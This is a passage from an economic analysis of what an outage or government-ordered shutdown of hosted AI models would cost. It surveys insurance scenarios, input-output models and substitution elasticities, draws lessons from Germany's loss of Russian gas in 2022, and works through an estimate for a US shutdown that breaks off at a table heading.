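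The economic loss was only about a tenth of the $5.9 billion that *Cloud Down* estimated for an outage of up to a day. This suggests that the extreme scenarios are a poor guide to ordinary failures, though it doesn't show the model was wrong, because Amazon lost one region and the scenario removes all of them. Estimates for the extreme scenarios also differ. A study described in Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) put the loss from a long outage at a leading cloud provider at $14.3 billion. That appears to be an insured loss, and it is more than three times the largest insured loss in *Cloud Down*.

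The Amazon figures are a weak test because both companies produced them with models within days of the outage. A proper test would compare a forecast with the total that insurers eventually paid in claims, and insurers rarely publish that figure for a single event.

Older loss figures are often even less reliable. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collected 93 estimates from 20 sources for 24 major cyber-attacks since 1998. Ten of the attacks had only one estimate or several identical ones, and many of the sources were popular lists of the worst computer viruses. Websites that give the same number may have copied it from one another.

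The standard estimate of losses from NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, is the White House's $10 billion. One competing estimate, $8 billion, comes from an off-the-cuff remark by Johansmeyer at an insurance workshop. The $3.5 trillion scenario is 350 times as large as the White House figure, and Johansmeyer doubts that anyone can extrapolate that far from so little data.

These were attacks rather than outages, but AI loss figures could spread the same way. Anyone who publishes one should give the footprint, outage length and share of revenue lost along with the total, so that readers can replace any assumption they don't believe.

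### No published figure for an AI provider

Insurers and risk analysts wrote a good deal about AI in 2026, but none of the main work estimates the dollar cost of an outage at an AI provider.

*Machine State of Mind*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts AI losses into six families: legal trouble from how a model is built or used, bad output, bad automated decisions, physical harm, criminal use, and failures in the AI supply chain. The last family includes outages and cases where a company or government withdraws a model, with the Fable 5 suspension as an example. The report provides a blank grid in which insurers can mark which of their policies would cover each family.

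The report also explains why the loss per firm is hard to estimate. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but it can't easily show what for. It also doesn't show whether AI helps the company's staff or has replaced them, which largely determines s. Questionnaires can fill some of these gaps, but the answers soon go out of date. An insurer may therefore know fairly well which firms an AI outage would affect and still be unable to estimate how much each would lose.

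In a report from Gallagher Re, the broker behind the malware model, Pocock asks how insurers can assess AI models that independent experts can't examine, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected partners can use. Even for public models, the usual tests measure accuracy on set tasks and don't show whether many customers would suffer failures at the same time, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Gallagher Re expects this uncertainty to lead to higher premiums, narrower cover or both. In an earlier paper, the company warned that flaws in shared models could cause losses across many industries at once, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

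*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies dependence on a few shared models as the clearest new problem for insurers, and found no public product that covers the combined losses when one provider's failure affects many insurers' customers. The comparison relies mostly on marketing material, regulatory filings and press reports, so actual contracts may differ.

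Shared models are hard to insure because many firms can lose money at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If their losses are independent, an insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If the firms all depend on the same model and its failure hits them together, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If the insurer must keep enough in reserve for a very bad year, and investors want a 5% annual return on that money, the premium per firm would be about $11,000 with independent losses and $60,000 with a shared model. Many firms would rather go uninsured than pay $60,000 to cover an expected loss of $10,000.

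Leung and colleagues compare several ways around this, including pools of insurers, a government guarantee and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event occurs. Such a bond needs a trigger that everyone can observe. Parametrix already monitors services like ChatGPT, partly so that insurers can design policies with such triggers. But hours of downtime may be a poor measure of actual losses. A four-hour outage that stops a bank's customer service could cost more than a two-day outage that delays its marketing.

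*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges that the risk of many AI claims at once is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but expects this to change quickly as firms rely on fewer providers for more important work. Recent outages fit the view that the risk is currently low. Thousands of users lost access on September 3, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), but none of the confirmed outages that day lasted four hours, so a policy with an eight-hour waiting period would have paid nothing.

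### Losses that insurers don't count

Most firms in *Cloud Down* have too little cyber insurance or none, which is the main reason insurers pay less than a fifth of the loss. Smaller firms are less likely to be insured. Businesses outside the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, bear 63% of the economic loss but receive only 57% of the insurance payments. Insurers' claims data will therefore be least informative about the small firms that may have the weakest fallbacks.

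Insurers' estimates leave out households, because business policies don't compensate someone who can't use a chatbot at home. If American users value AI as much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found on average, a month without it would cost them about $14 billion, nearly as much as the loss in the main cloud scenario. Part of the $14 billion reflects use at work, however.

The outages in insurance scenarios are also too short. The longest outage in *Cloud Down* lasts 11 days, and the longest average outage in Georgiou's malware attack scenarios is 30 days. The formula applies the same loss to every day, which is reasonable for a week but not for several months, when some firms would recover and others would run out of cash and close.

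Insurance might not cover a government-ordered shutdown at all. According to the white paper's summary of common cyber cover, insurers may offer protection against the "unintentional outage" of a computer system, and a deliberate withdrawal is hard to describe as unintentional. Cover for a supplier's downtime might still apply if the firm has a written contract with the supplier, depending on the policy's wording. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start explicitly limiting or excluding claims from a single AI provider's failure.

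Such exclusions would reduce the insured loss from a shutdown but not the economic loss. Firms would have to bear the cost themselves, which would give them more reason to oppose the order.

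## Input-output models and the role of substitution

Insurers' scenarios mostly count losses only at the firms that lose a service. To estimate K, the knock-on losses to everyone else, an analyst also has to know what each industry buys from every other industry, which statistical agencies record in *input-output tables*. Economists have used these tables to estimate the cost of blackouts, but their estimates for the same blackout can differ more than a hundredfold. Most of the difference comes from economists' assumptions about substitution, which means replacing a missing input with something else.

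### What the table records

An imaginary economy has two industries, software and office services (accounting, staffing and so on). Each produces $100 million a day:

| Seller | Sold to software firms | Sold to office services | Sold to final buyers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Office services | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Value added | 60 | 70 | | |

Each row shows where an industry's output goes, and each column shows what goes into making it. Software firms buy $10 million from each other and $30 million from office services, which leaves $60 million of value added. GDP is total value added, or 60 + 70 = $130 million a day.

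Dividing each purchase by the buyer's output gives a recipe. A dollar of software takes 10 cents of software and 30 cents of office services. Written as a grid of numbers, or matrix, the recipes form A, with rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1). Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, reasoned that output must cover both what industries use up and what final buyers want, so output = A × output + final demand. Solving for output gives the Leontief equation:

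**x = (I − A)⁻¹ f**

Here x lists each industry's output, f lists final demand, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The exponent −1 denotes an inverse, and multiplying by an inverse is the matrix equivalent of dividing.

The Leontief inverse adds up a chain of orders. To sell one more dollar of software, software firms need 30 cents of office services, whose providers need 6 cents of software, and so on. The chain totals $1.20 of software and $0.40 of office services.

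### Inoperability

Haimes and Jiang turned this into a model of risk in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001), and Haimes developed it further with Santos. Their measure is *inoperability*, the fraction of its normal output that an industry cannot produce:

**q = (I − A∗)⁻¹ c∗**

The list q gives each industry's inoperability, and the list c∗ gives the initial shock, usually defined as the final demand each industry loses as a fraction of its normal output. A∗ holds the share of each industry's output that each other industry buys. Since both industries in the example have the same output, A∗ equals A.

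Suppose final buyers cut their software purchases by $50 million a day, so c∗ is (0.5, 0). The model then consists of two equations:

- Software's inoperability = 0.1 × software's + 0.2 × office services' + 0.5
- Office services' inoperability = 0.3 × software's + 0.1 × office services'

In the solution, software loses 60% of its output and office services lose 20%. Office services lose 15% at first, because software firms normally buy 30% of their output and now need half as much. Later rounds of cancelled orders raise the loss to 20%.

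Multiplying by value added gives a loss of 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = $50 million a day, which equals the drop in final buyers' spending. The model shows which industries bear the loss but does not increase the total.

The ordinary Leontief equation gives the same answer, a fall of $60 million in software output and $20 million in office services. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, therefore argue that the inoperability model is just an application of the standard one. *Return of the inoperability* (2019) responds by proposing a new role for the concept. The argument matters to an analyst pricing an AI shutdown mainly because the inoperability model has the same weaknesses as the Leontief model.

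### Recovery over time

The basic model gives one level of inoperability for as long as the shock lasts. A dynamic version lets each industry close part of the gap every day:

**q tomorrow = q today + R × (A∗ × q today + c∗ − q today)**

R is the speed of recovery. If R is 0.5 for both industries and software's customers all come back, c∗ drops to zero and output recovers like this:

| Inoperability | Last day of the shock | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later |
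|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| Office services | 20% | 20% | 16% | 12% |

Office services don't recover at all on the first day, because software firms are still ordering less from them. The recovery costs another $110 million, more than two further days of the shock would have. That figure leaves out C, the work people catch up on later.

*Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) applies a dynamic model to critical infrastructure. Analysts can also use records of how recovery progressed instead of assuming its speed. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025) describes a study of the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States that used inoperabilities of 26%, 20% and 7% for the three days. The study estimated the loss at up to $6.53 billion, including $2.12 billion directly from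 the electricity industry.

### Lost customers and lost supplies

Santos and Haimes, in *Input–Output Modeling for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*, present Leontief's model as a way to study changes in consumption, whereas an AI shutdown is a loss of supply. In the example, the output of office services falls because software firms order less from them, but in a real shutdown it would fall because office staff had lost their software.

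A variant named after the economist Ambica Ghosh runs the calculation in the other direction, from suppliers to customers. If a supply problem cuts software output by the same 60%, office services' output falls by 13% in the Ghosh model, compared with 20% in the demand model. The effect is smaller because office services buy $20 million of software but sell $30 million of services to software firms.

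Both versions measure dependence by spending, so they seriously understate dependence on cheap but essential inputs. If nobody in office services could work without software, a 60% cut in software would reduce output there by 60%. Analysts who think an input is essential in this way use a *critical input* model, which cuts the output of every industry that depends on the input by the same percentage as the input.

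Sprintson and Oughton applied all three approaches to the Texas blackouts of February 2021:

| Model | What it follows | Estimated indirect US loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inoperability | Suppliers' lost orders | $45 million to $130 million |
| Leontief and Ghosh combined | Lost orders and lost supplies, in proportion to spending | $118 million to $340 million |
| Critical input | Every industry, in proportion to the lost electricity | $5.8 billion to $16.8 billion |

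Each row gives a range because the blackout was measured in three ways: by households cut off, by electricity not delivered, and by the drop in night-time light that satellites recorded. The choice of measure changes the estimate about threefold, while the choice of model changes it about 130-fold. The critical input figures also seem to count sales instead of value added. They imply an economy of about $47 trillion, more than 1.5 times US GDP.

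There is no good benchmark for deciding between the models. Sprintson and Oughton compare their results with an earlier estimate of $664 million, but that estimate also came from an inoperability model. For AI, models based on spending probably underestimate the cost of a shutdown, because a subscription is cheap compared with the value of the work it supports. The critical input model overestimates the cost because it leaves out every fallback.

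All three models also keep the recipes fixed, so a firm that loses an input cannot switch to another one. Nor can it use up its inventories or make up production later. Sprintson and Oughton cite earlier research in which fixed recipes led to overestimates of up to 41%, and other work in which changing the assumptions about inventories doubled the estimate.

### Building a row for AI

National input-output tables have no separate row for AI. Spending on AI probably falls mostly under software, data processing and similar services, alongside spending on many products that would survive a shutdown.

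Combining products like this can distort a model badly. *The "Baqaee-Farhi approach" and a Russian gas embargo* (Geerolf, 2022) found that a model of Germany's gas supply had put gas, electricity and water in one sector and treated everything within a sector as interchangeable, so factories that ran out of gas could in effect use water. Under the same assumption, a table that combines AI with web hosting would let firms replace AI with web hosting.

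To build an AI row, an analyst would start with the providers' revenue from business customers and divide it among industries using surveys of firms' spending. The analyst would then have to subtract the same amounts from the existing rows so that the table still balances. AI that firms build for themselves needs a separate estimate, because no one buys it.

This row shows what each industry pays for AI, but the analyst also needs to know how much of each industry's output depends on it. *C-SWIM* (2026), a model of the damage a severe solar storm would cause by disabling satellites, offers a template. It lists the fraction of each industry's productivity that depends on each satellite service, then combines this with how much of the service is lost:

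**Direct loss = industry's value added × sum over services of (dependence × share of service lost)**

The table applies the formula to two kinds of AI in an imaginary region, with losses in millions of dollars a day:

| Industry | Value added | Dependence on hosted models | Dependence on payment screening | Loss without hosted models | Loss without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 100 | 4% | 1% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
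| Retail | 80 | 1% | 20% | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Banking | 60 | 3% | 10% | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Total | 240 | | | 6.6 | 29.6 |

Surveys could supply the figures for hosted models. If AI assists 15% of consultants' hours and s is 0.26, as the survey of time savings implies, their dependence on AI is 0.15 × 0.26, or about 4%. For payment screening, the figures would have to come from drills or a register of essential services. Retailers appear to depend very little on AI unless the shutdown includes this screening.

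*C-SWIM* then uses a Ghosh model, with US industries grouped into 13 sectors, to pass the direct losses along supply chains. Doing this for AI could count some lost retail sales twice. If the 20% already includes sales that fail because banks can't approve payments, passing the banks' losses on to retailers counts those sales again. Adding dependencies together also overcounts when one sale needs both services.

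No one seems to have published an input-output model of an AI shutdown, though some recent work comes close. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, treats AI as an imported input that firms buy each period, which would fit naturally into an input-output table. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) models losses across an insurer's customers but does not use input-output tables.

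A network of individual firms could be more useful than a table of industries because it could include a particular AI provider. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) describes a suitable experiment, which holds one firm's output at zero for 12 periods, then lets the firm return, and follows the network for 30 periods in total. The results include the largest loss in any one period and the total loss over all 30. Adding an AI provider would require data on its business customers, which providers don't publish.

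### Small shocks and large ones

Hulten's theorem provides a much simpler way to estimate the effect of losing an input, without an input-output table. Under the theorem, a small shock to one part of the economy affects GDP in proportion to that part's sales. If oil sales equal 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less efficient, GDP falls by 0.02%. Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that for small shocks in a perfectly competitive economy, the complexity of supply chains and the availability of substitutes do not change the result.

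Firms buy an input until the last dollar they spend on it earns about a dollar, so losing a little of it costs them roughly what they were paying for it. If American firms spent 1% of GDP on AI and AI became 10% less efficient, GDP would fall by about 0.1%.

AI fits the theorem's assumptions poorly. A few providers dominate the market, so prices may not reflect costs, and many people use chatbots for free. The bigger problem is that the theorem applies to small shocks, and a shutdown is a large one that, like a blackout, takes away even the most valuable uses.

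Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, corrected the theorem for large shocks. Their correction uses the rise in the input's share of spending as a sign of how badly people need it:

**Loss ≈ (share before + half the rise in the share) × fall in the input**

Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. Using the original 2% to estimate the damage from the oil shocks of those years would therefore give too low a figure. Baqaee and Farhi find that accounting for the rise almost triples the estimate.

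The formula uses natural logarithms for large falls, so a 30% cut counts as 0.36. If a country loses 30% of an input and spending on it rises from 1.2% to 4.8% of the total, the loss is (1.2% + 1.8%) × 0.36, or about 1.1%, where 1.8% is half the rise in the spending share. Without this correction for the rising share, the loss would be 0.4%.

### The elasticity of substitution

Nobody can observe the rise in AI's share of spending before a shutdown, but an analyst can calculate it by assuming an *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily other inputs can replace AI. An elasticity of zero means they cannot replace it at all, as in a fixed recipe, and higher values mean replacement is easier.

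If the elasticity stays constant however much AI is lost, the formula is:

**Output = [a × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ − 1))**

Here a is AI's normal share of costs, g is the fraction of AI that remains, σ is the elasticity, and output is expressed as a fraction of its normal level. When σ = 1, the formula becomes output = g^a.

Suppose AI makes up 2% of costs and 90% of it vanishes, so g is 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and 0.1 to the power −1 is 10. The bracket comes to 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 = 1.18. The exponent outside the bracket is also −1, so output is 1 ÷ 1.18 = 0.85 and the loss is 15%. The next table compares elasticities, assuming that the rest of the economy's inputs stay the same:

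| Elasticity | Loss if 10% of AI vanishes | Loss if 90% vanishes | Relative price of the remaining AI after a 90% loss | AI's share of costs after a 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21% | 2.7% | 3 times normal | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.21% | 4.5% | 10 times | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.22% | 15% | 100 times | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.26% | 73% | 100,000 times | 99.5% |

The elasticity of substitution hardly affects the economic cost when 10% of AI is shut down, as Hulten's theorem implies, but when 90% is shut down, it determines whether the result is a mild recession or a collapse.

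The two columns on the right provide a check. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, recommend rejecting a forecast if it implies an unreasonable share of spending. An elasticity of 0.2 fails this test because it implies that firms would pay 100,000 times the normal price for a chatbot, when they would instead go back to working without one.

The formula is unsuitable for estimating the loss if all AI disappears. At any elasticity of 1 or less, it gives zero output, yet the economy worked well enough in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For a full shutdown, a better approach is to estimate what people can produce with their fallbacks, which is what s measures. The survey of time savings implies a direct loss of about 2% of output if everyone goes back to working without generative AI. The loss could be much larger in the first few days, because going back takes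 time.

### Why elasticities rise with time

The longer people have to adjust to losing something, the more ways they find to replace it, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. A glassmaker can't switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight but may be able to do so within months. An office that loses its AI system has few options in the first few hours. Within a week it can move staff between tasks, within a month hire temporary workers, and within a year buy or write ordinary software for some of the work.

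Data on supply chains fit this pattern. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, cite one study that found firms could hardly replace missing inputs within a quarter, and another that found some replacement over a year. They divide the adjustment into four stages:

| Stage | What can change |
|---|---|
| Short run | Nothing; firms share out the shortage in proportion to their usual orders |
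| Medium run | Prices and suppliers |
| Long run | Prices, suppliers and where people work |
| Very long run | All of these, and production methods |

A shortage can cost much more in the short run than in the long run. Suppose the world loses 5% of its supply of integrated circuits, a $500 billion market. In the long run, Hulten's theorem implies a loss of about 5% of $500 billion, or $25 billion. In the short run, the shortage could stop production of 5% of all final goods that contain circuits. Such goods are worth about $5 trillion in total, so the loss would be about $250 billion.

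Elliott and Jackson argue that a low elasticity of substitution isn't enough to model the short run. In the usual models, prices adjust at once, so scarce chips go to whoever values them most. In a real shortage, a carmaker may have idle workers and half-finished cars while a toymaker still receives its usual chips. An abrupt AI shutdown with a few exemptions could be wasteful in the same way if officials divided the remaining computing power in proportion to past use.

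The $250 billion is an upper limit, because the loss is smaller if some producers of the same good don't use the missing input. This suggests a smaller loss from an AI shutdown, since Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70% of workers regularly used generative AI. Customers could turn to producers that don't rely on AI, although those would soon run out of capacity.

Elasticities are also higher for a whole economy than for a single firm, because customers can move between firms. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows how this could work with AI. In its model, every firm combines people who manage AI and people who work by hand in fixed proportions, so no firm can replace one with the other. The economy as a whole still can, because output shifts between firms that use AI to different degrees.

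Direct estimates of this elasticity for AI are scarce. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* found none for Latin America and tried values from 0.8 to 1.6 for the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. In the example above, the two ends of that range would mean losses of 6.0% and 3.1% when 90% of AI vanishes. But the study uses these values to model a gradual change in AI's price. Over the first days of a shutdown, the elasticity would probably be much lower, and in the outage data, many people wait even when a rival model is available.

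### The dispute over Russian gas

In 2022, economists used these methods to advise German policymakers on whether the country could manage without Russian gas, which had made up about 55% of its gas supply. On March 7, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a group including Moll and Schularick forecast that an immediate cut-off would cost Germany at most 3% of a year's output.

The group estimated the loss in three ways. A model of trade between 30 industries in 40 countries gave 0.2% to 0.3%. Baqaee and Farhi's correction gave about 1%. The constant-elasticity formula gave 2.3% for a 30% cut in gas, assuming an elasticity of 0.1 and a cost share of 1%. The group rounded this up to 3% to allow for effects the models left out.

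Many people in Germany thought this was far too low. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that using such models was irresponsible. Studies for trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6% to 12%. The main fear was that a lack of gas would stop glassmaking, then bottling, then the supply of medicine.

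Geerolf made the most detailed technical case against the forecast. The trade model described a permanent change after the economy had fully adjusted, and assumed that workers could move freely between industries, although a chemical engineer can't quickly become a banker. The constant-elasticity calculation implied that gas would become 35 times as expensive relative to everything else, which no government would tolerate. Many customers also had long-term contracts that protected them from high prices, and Germany's emergency plan put households ahead of industry. Geerolf concluded that factories would have to cut back much more than the models implied.

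Germany decided to keep importing Russian gas, but Russia reduced the flow through its main pipeline in June and stopped it completely at the end of August. The lost gas was 41% of Germany's usual consumption between July 2022 and March 2023. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 percentage points of this. Germans also used 20% less gas than usual, and half of that saving went into storage.

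The economy did not collapse. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production fell by nearly 20% in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in others, so Moll and colleagues found no sign of a cascade. BASF cut ammonia production in Germany and brought in ammonia from its plants abroad and from other suppliers.

Germany's spending on gas rose from about 1% of its total spending to about 4% at the peak. With 20% less gas, that implies a price about five times as high, which gives a rough elasticity of 0.14. At that elasticity, the formula gives a loss of 0.5% of output. The critics were right that the elasticity was low, but it was far enough above zero to prevent a disaster.

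The size of the loss is still in dispute. In *Can Price Controls be Optimal?*, Krebs and Weber (2024) estimate it at 4% of GDP over one year, similar to the short-run losses from the COVID-19 pandemic. Their figure covers the whole energy crisis, including high prices that had begun before the invasion, so it doesn't measure the cut-off alone. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Moll and Schularick were defending their own forecast and Krebs had written one of the studies that predicted 12%. Because GDP was almost flat in the year after the cut-off, a 4% loss is much harder to rule out than a 12% loss, which would implausibly mean that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%.

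Moll and colleagues accept that they left out an important effect. People with high energy bills spend less on other things, and other people lose their jobs as a result. An AI shutdown could have a similar effect if it put people out of work, and none of the formulas in this section include it.

### What the gas dispute teaches about AI

Germany's gas use fell by 20%, whereas a shutdown of all hosted models could remove nearly all the AI that most firms use. If AI is 2% of costs and the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, losing 20% of the AI reduces output by 0.7%, but losing 90% reduces it by 73%. The German result therefore supports a low estimate of the cost of losing one provider, but is weak evidence about the cost of losing all of them.

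Germany also had other gas suppliers, but AI users would have no alternative provider if the order covered all of them. If only one country shut AI down, its firms could still buy finished translations, designs or software from companies abroad that had AI, much as BASF imported ammonia. The country would lose some production, but the firms that needed those products could carry on. A worldwide shutdown would remove this option.

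Timing also helped. Moll and colleagues calculate that even if Russian gas had stopped on April 1, German storage would still have been about 25% full at the end of the following winter, because households need little gas in summer. For AI, the closest equivalent to stored gas is a downloaded model.

High prices caused much of the drop in Germany's gas use. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) stresses that the forecasts assumed people would still have an incentive to save gas. The government preserved that incentive by giving households and firms a fixed payment based on their past consumption instead of capping the price, so anyone who used less gas still saved the full market price. In an AI shutdown, officials would probably decide who kept access, and they wouldn't know which users could most easily do without it. They could get closer to the German result by letting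 exempt users sell their share of the remaining computing power.

The dispute also suggests how to treat warnings from industry. BASF's managers knew how hard it was to run their plants without gas, but their customers needed ammonia, which they could get elsewhere. Companies that depend on AI could overlook such substitutes in good faith, and companies that sell it would have an interest in a high estimate. An official could ask each company what its customers would do if its product disappeared for a month.

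Cascades sometimes happen. The 2011 earthquake in Japan reduced the country's GDP growth by an estimated 0.47 percentage points, according to a study cited by Elliott and Jackson. Less than 0.1 points of this came from the disaster area itself, and most of the rest spread through supply chains. Ammonia is much the same whoever makes it, but a factory may need a part that only one supplier produces. Chatbots for general office work are probably more like ammonia. A fraud filter that a bank has trained on its own customers, or an agent that connects to all of a company's systems, is more like the specialised part. Using one elasticity of substitution for both would hide the losses most likely to spread.

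## A worked estimate of a US shutdown and how to check it

This example combines these methods to estimate the cost of an order that makes every hosted general-purpose model unavailable in the United States, without warning, on an ordinary Tuesday. The order covers chatbots, coding agents and the models built into search engines and office software. Ordinary software and older machine learning keep running, so banks can still screen payments. Firms may keep using models already installed on their own machines but may not install more. Other countries keep their AI, and Americans may buy finished work from them.

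The calculation covers shutdowns of one day, thirty days (21 of them working days) and one year (250 working days), with AI use frozen at its autumn 2026 level. It uses rounded figures of $31 trillion a year for US GDP and $16 trillion for employees' total pay and benefits. Many of the other inputs are guesses and are labeled as such.

### Provider revenue

Customers wouldn't pay for AI if it were worth less to them than its price, so providers' US sales give a rough lower bound on AI's value to them. Current US sales are hard to determine because providers usually report worldwide totals, and the US figure that Collis gave for 2024 is far out of date. This estimate uses $75 billion a year, with a range of $35 billion to $150 billion. That comes to $0.2 billion a day, $6 billion for thirty days and $75 billion for the year.

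The range is wide almost entirely because the American share of the providers' revenue is unknown. Some sales are also counted twice in the industry's accounts, as when a company buys access to a model and resells it inside a coding tool.

### Time saved at work

In August 2026, workers' answers implied that generative AI saved 2.1% of all work hours. Replacing those hours at normal rates of pay would cost 2.1% of $16 trillion, or $336 billion a year, which is $1.34 billion per working day.

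That figure needs two adjustments. The first multiplies the daily loss by a disruption factor. On the first day, people wait to see whether the service will come back, as many of Wu's traders probably did, or look for instructions they haven't used in a year. Over a year, firms can hire people and write ordinary software, so the factor should fall below 1. The second subtracts work that people catch up on later. Chileans recovered nearly half of the activity they lost in the 2025 blackout, and Wu's traders recovered about 27%.

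| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours that AI saves | 1% | 2.1% | 3% |
| Yearly value of all work | $16 trillion | $16 trillion | $31 trillion |
| Loss per working day before adjustments | $0.64 billion | $1.34 billion | $3.72 billion |
| Disruption factor (day, thirty days, year) | 1, 1, 0.6 | 2, 1.2, 0.8 | 3, 1.5, 1 |
| Share of work caught up later (day, thirty days, year) | 50%, 20%, 0 | 40%, 10%, 0 | 25%, 0, 0 |
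| **Loss, one day** | **$0.3 billion** | **$1.6 billion** | **$8.4 billion** |
| **Loss, thirty days** | **$11 billion** | **$30 billion** | **$117 billion** |
| **Loss, one year** | **$96 billion** | **$270 billion** | **$930 billion** |

The central one-day figure, for example, is 1.34 × 2 × 0.6 = $1.6 billion.

The low case uses 1% of hours because people may overstate the time they save or, like the Korean workers Suh and Oh studied, take most of it as leisure. The high case uses 3% because the survey undercounts the heaviest users' savings and misses AI agents that run without a person. The high case also values each hour at GDP per hour instead of hourly pay. Hourly pay is the right measure if employers can pay someone to work the missing hours. If they can't, the offices and machines those workers would have used also produce less, and the loss is nearly twice as large.

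The share of hours saved matters most in the estimate for a year-long shutdown because it varies threefold. The disruption factor matters just as much for a one-day shutdown, and the evidence for it is weaker because nobody has measured it for a whole economy.

### What households would accept

According to the March 2026 survey, American users would need $172 billion a year to go without AI, or $0.47 billion a day. The July estimate from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is $183 billion a year, or $0.50 billion a day and $15 billion over thirty days. With the alternative payment limits considered earlier, the yearly figure ranges from $90 billion to $280 billion.

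Users' answers vary widely. In Collis's earlier results, 44% of users would have accepted $1 to give up AI for a month, while 12% would have refused $400.

Only the thirty-day figure matches the survey question, which was about one month. People can usually put off a task such as planning a holiday until tomorrow, so a one-day shutdown probably costs less than a thirtieth as much as a one-month shutdown. A one-year shutdown may cost more than twelve times as much as a one-month shutdown, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect.

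### Substitution

The inputs to the constant-elasticity formula from the last section are AI's share of costs, the fraction of AI that remains and the elasticity of substitution. The assumed revenue of $75 billion puts AI's share at 0.24% of GDP. Suppose that models on firms' own machines supply a tenth of the AI that people used before. This is also a guess, and it may be too high, since Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses used open models.

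At an elasticity of 0.5, the bracket in the formula is 0.0024 × 10 + 0.9976 = 1.0216. Output is 1 ÷ 1.0216 = 0.979 of normal, a loss of 2.1%. A working day's GDP is $124 billion, so the loss is $2.6 billion, or $1.6 billion after people make up 40% of the lost output. The table uses higher elasticities for longer shutdowns and the same deductions for catching up as before.

| Length | Elasticity (low, central, high) | Output lost | Loss after catching up |
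|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.4, 0.5, 1 | 4.6%, 2.1%, 0.55% | $4.3 billion, $1.6 billion, $0.3 billion |
| Thirty days | 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 2.1%, 0.94%, 0.55% | $55 billion, $22 billion, $11 billion |
| One year | 0.7, 1, 2 | 0.94%, 0.55%, 0.33% | $290 billion, $170 billion, $100 billion |

The estimated loss from a one-day shutdown depends mostly on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.2 would imply that the country loses more than half of its output, which is as implausible here as in the last section. When substitution is hard, the loss also depends heavily on the fraction of AI that remains. If a twentieth remained instead of a tenth, the central one-day loss would double.

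### Which figures can be added

Here are the four methods together, in billions of dollars, with ranges in brackets:

| Method | One day | Thirty days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider revenue | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 6 (3–12) | 75 (35–150) |
| Time saved at work | 1.6 (0.3–8.4) | 30 (11–117) | 270 (96–930) |
| Household compensation | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 15 (7–23) | 183 (90–280) |
| Substitution | 1.6 (0.3–4.3) | 22 (11–55) | 170 (100–290) |

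Adding up a column would count much of the loss two or three times. Time savings and the substitution model are two estimates of the same lost output, so one can only serve as a check on the other. They agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it seems, because both use the same deductions for catching up and because using an elasticity of 0.4 instead of 0.5 for the first day would more than double the estimated loss.

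Provider revenue also overlaps with time savings. Suppose a firm pays $20 for AI that saves it $100 of labour. After the shutdown, the firm is $80 worse off, because it loses $100 of help but keeps its $20, and the provider is $20 worse off. Together they lose $100, but adding the provider's revenue to the value of the time saved would give $120. The true loss is slightly under $100, because the provider no longer buys electricity to run the model.

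Household compensation, by contrast, is already net of the subscription, because people who name a price for giving up AI know that they would also stop paying for it, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain. An analyst may therefore add providers' lost revenue from private customers as a separate loss, but it is small enough to ignore here.

The household figure includes some work use, which is already counted in the time savings. The combined estimate therefore counts only half of the household figure, as private use, though the survey doesn't show what the right share is.

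The estimate still needs K, the knock-on losses. Rose and colleagues found moderate indirect effects for blackouts in Los Angeles, and the combined estimate sets K at 20% of the work loss, with a range of 0% to 50%. Input-output models can't narrow that range much, because their estimates for Texas differed so widely.

| Billions of dollars | One day | Thirty days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
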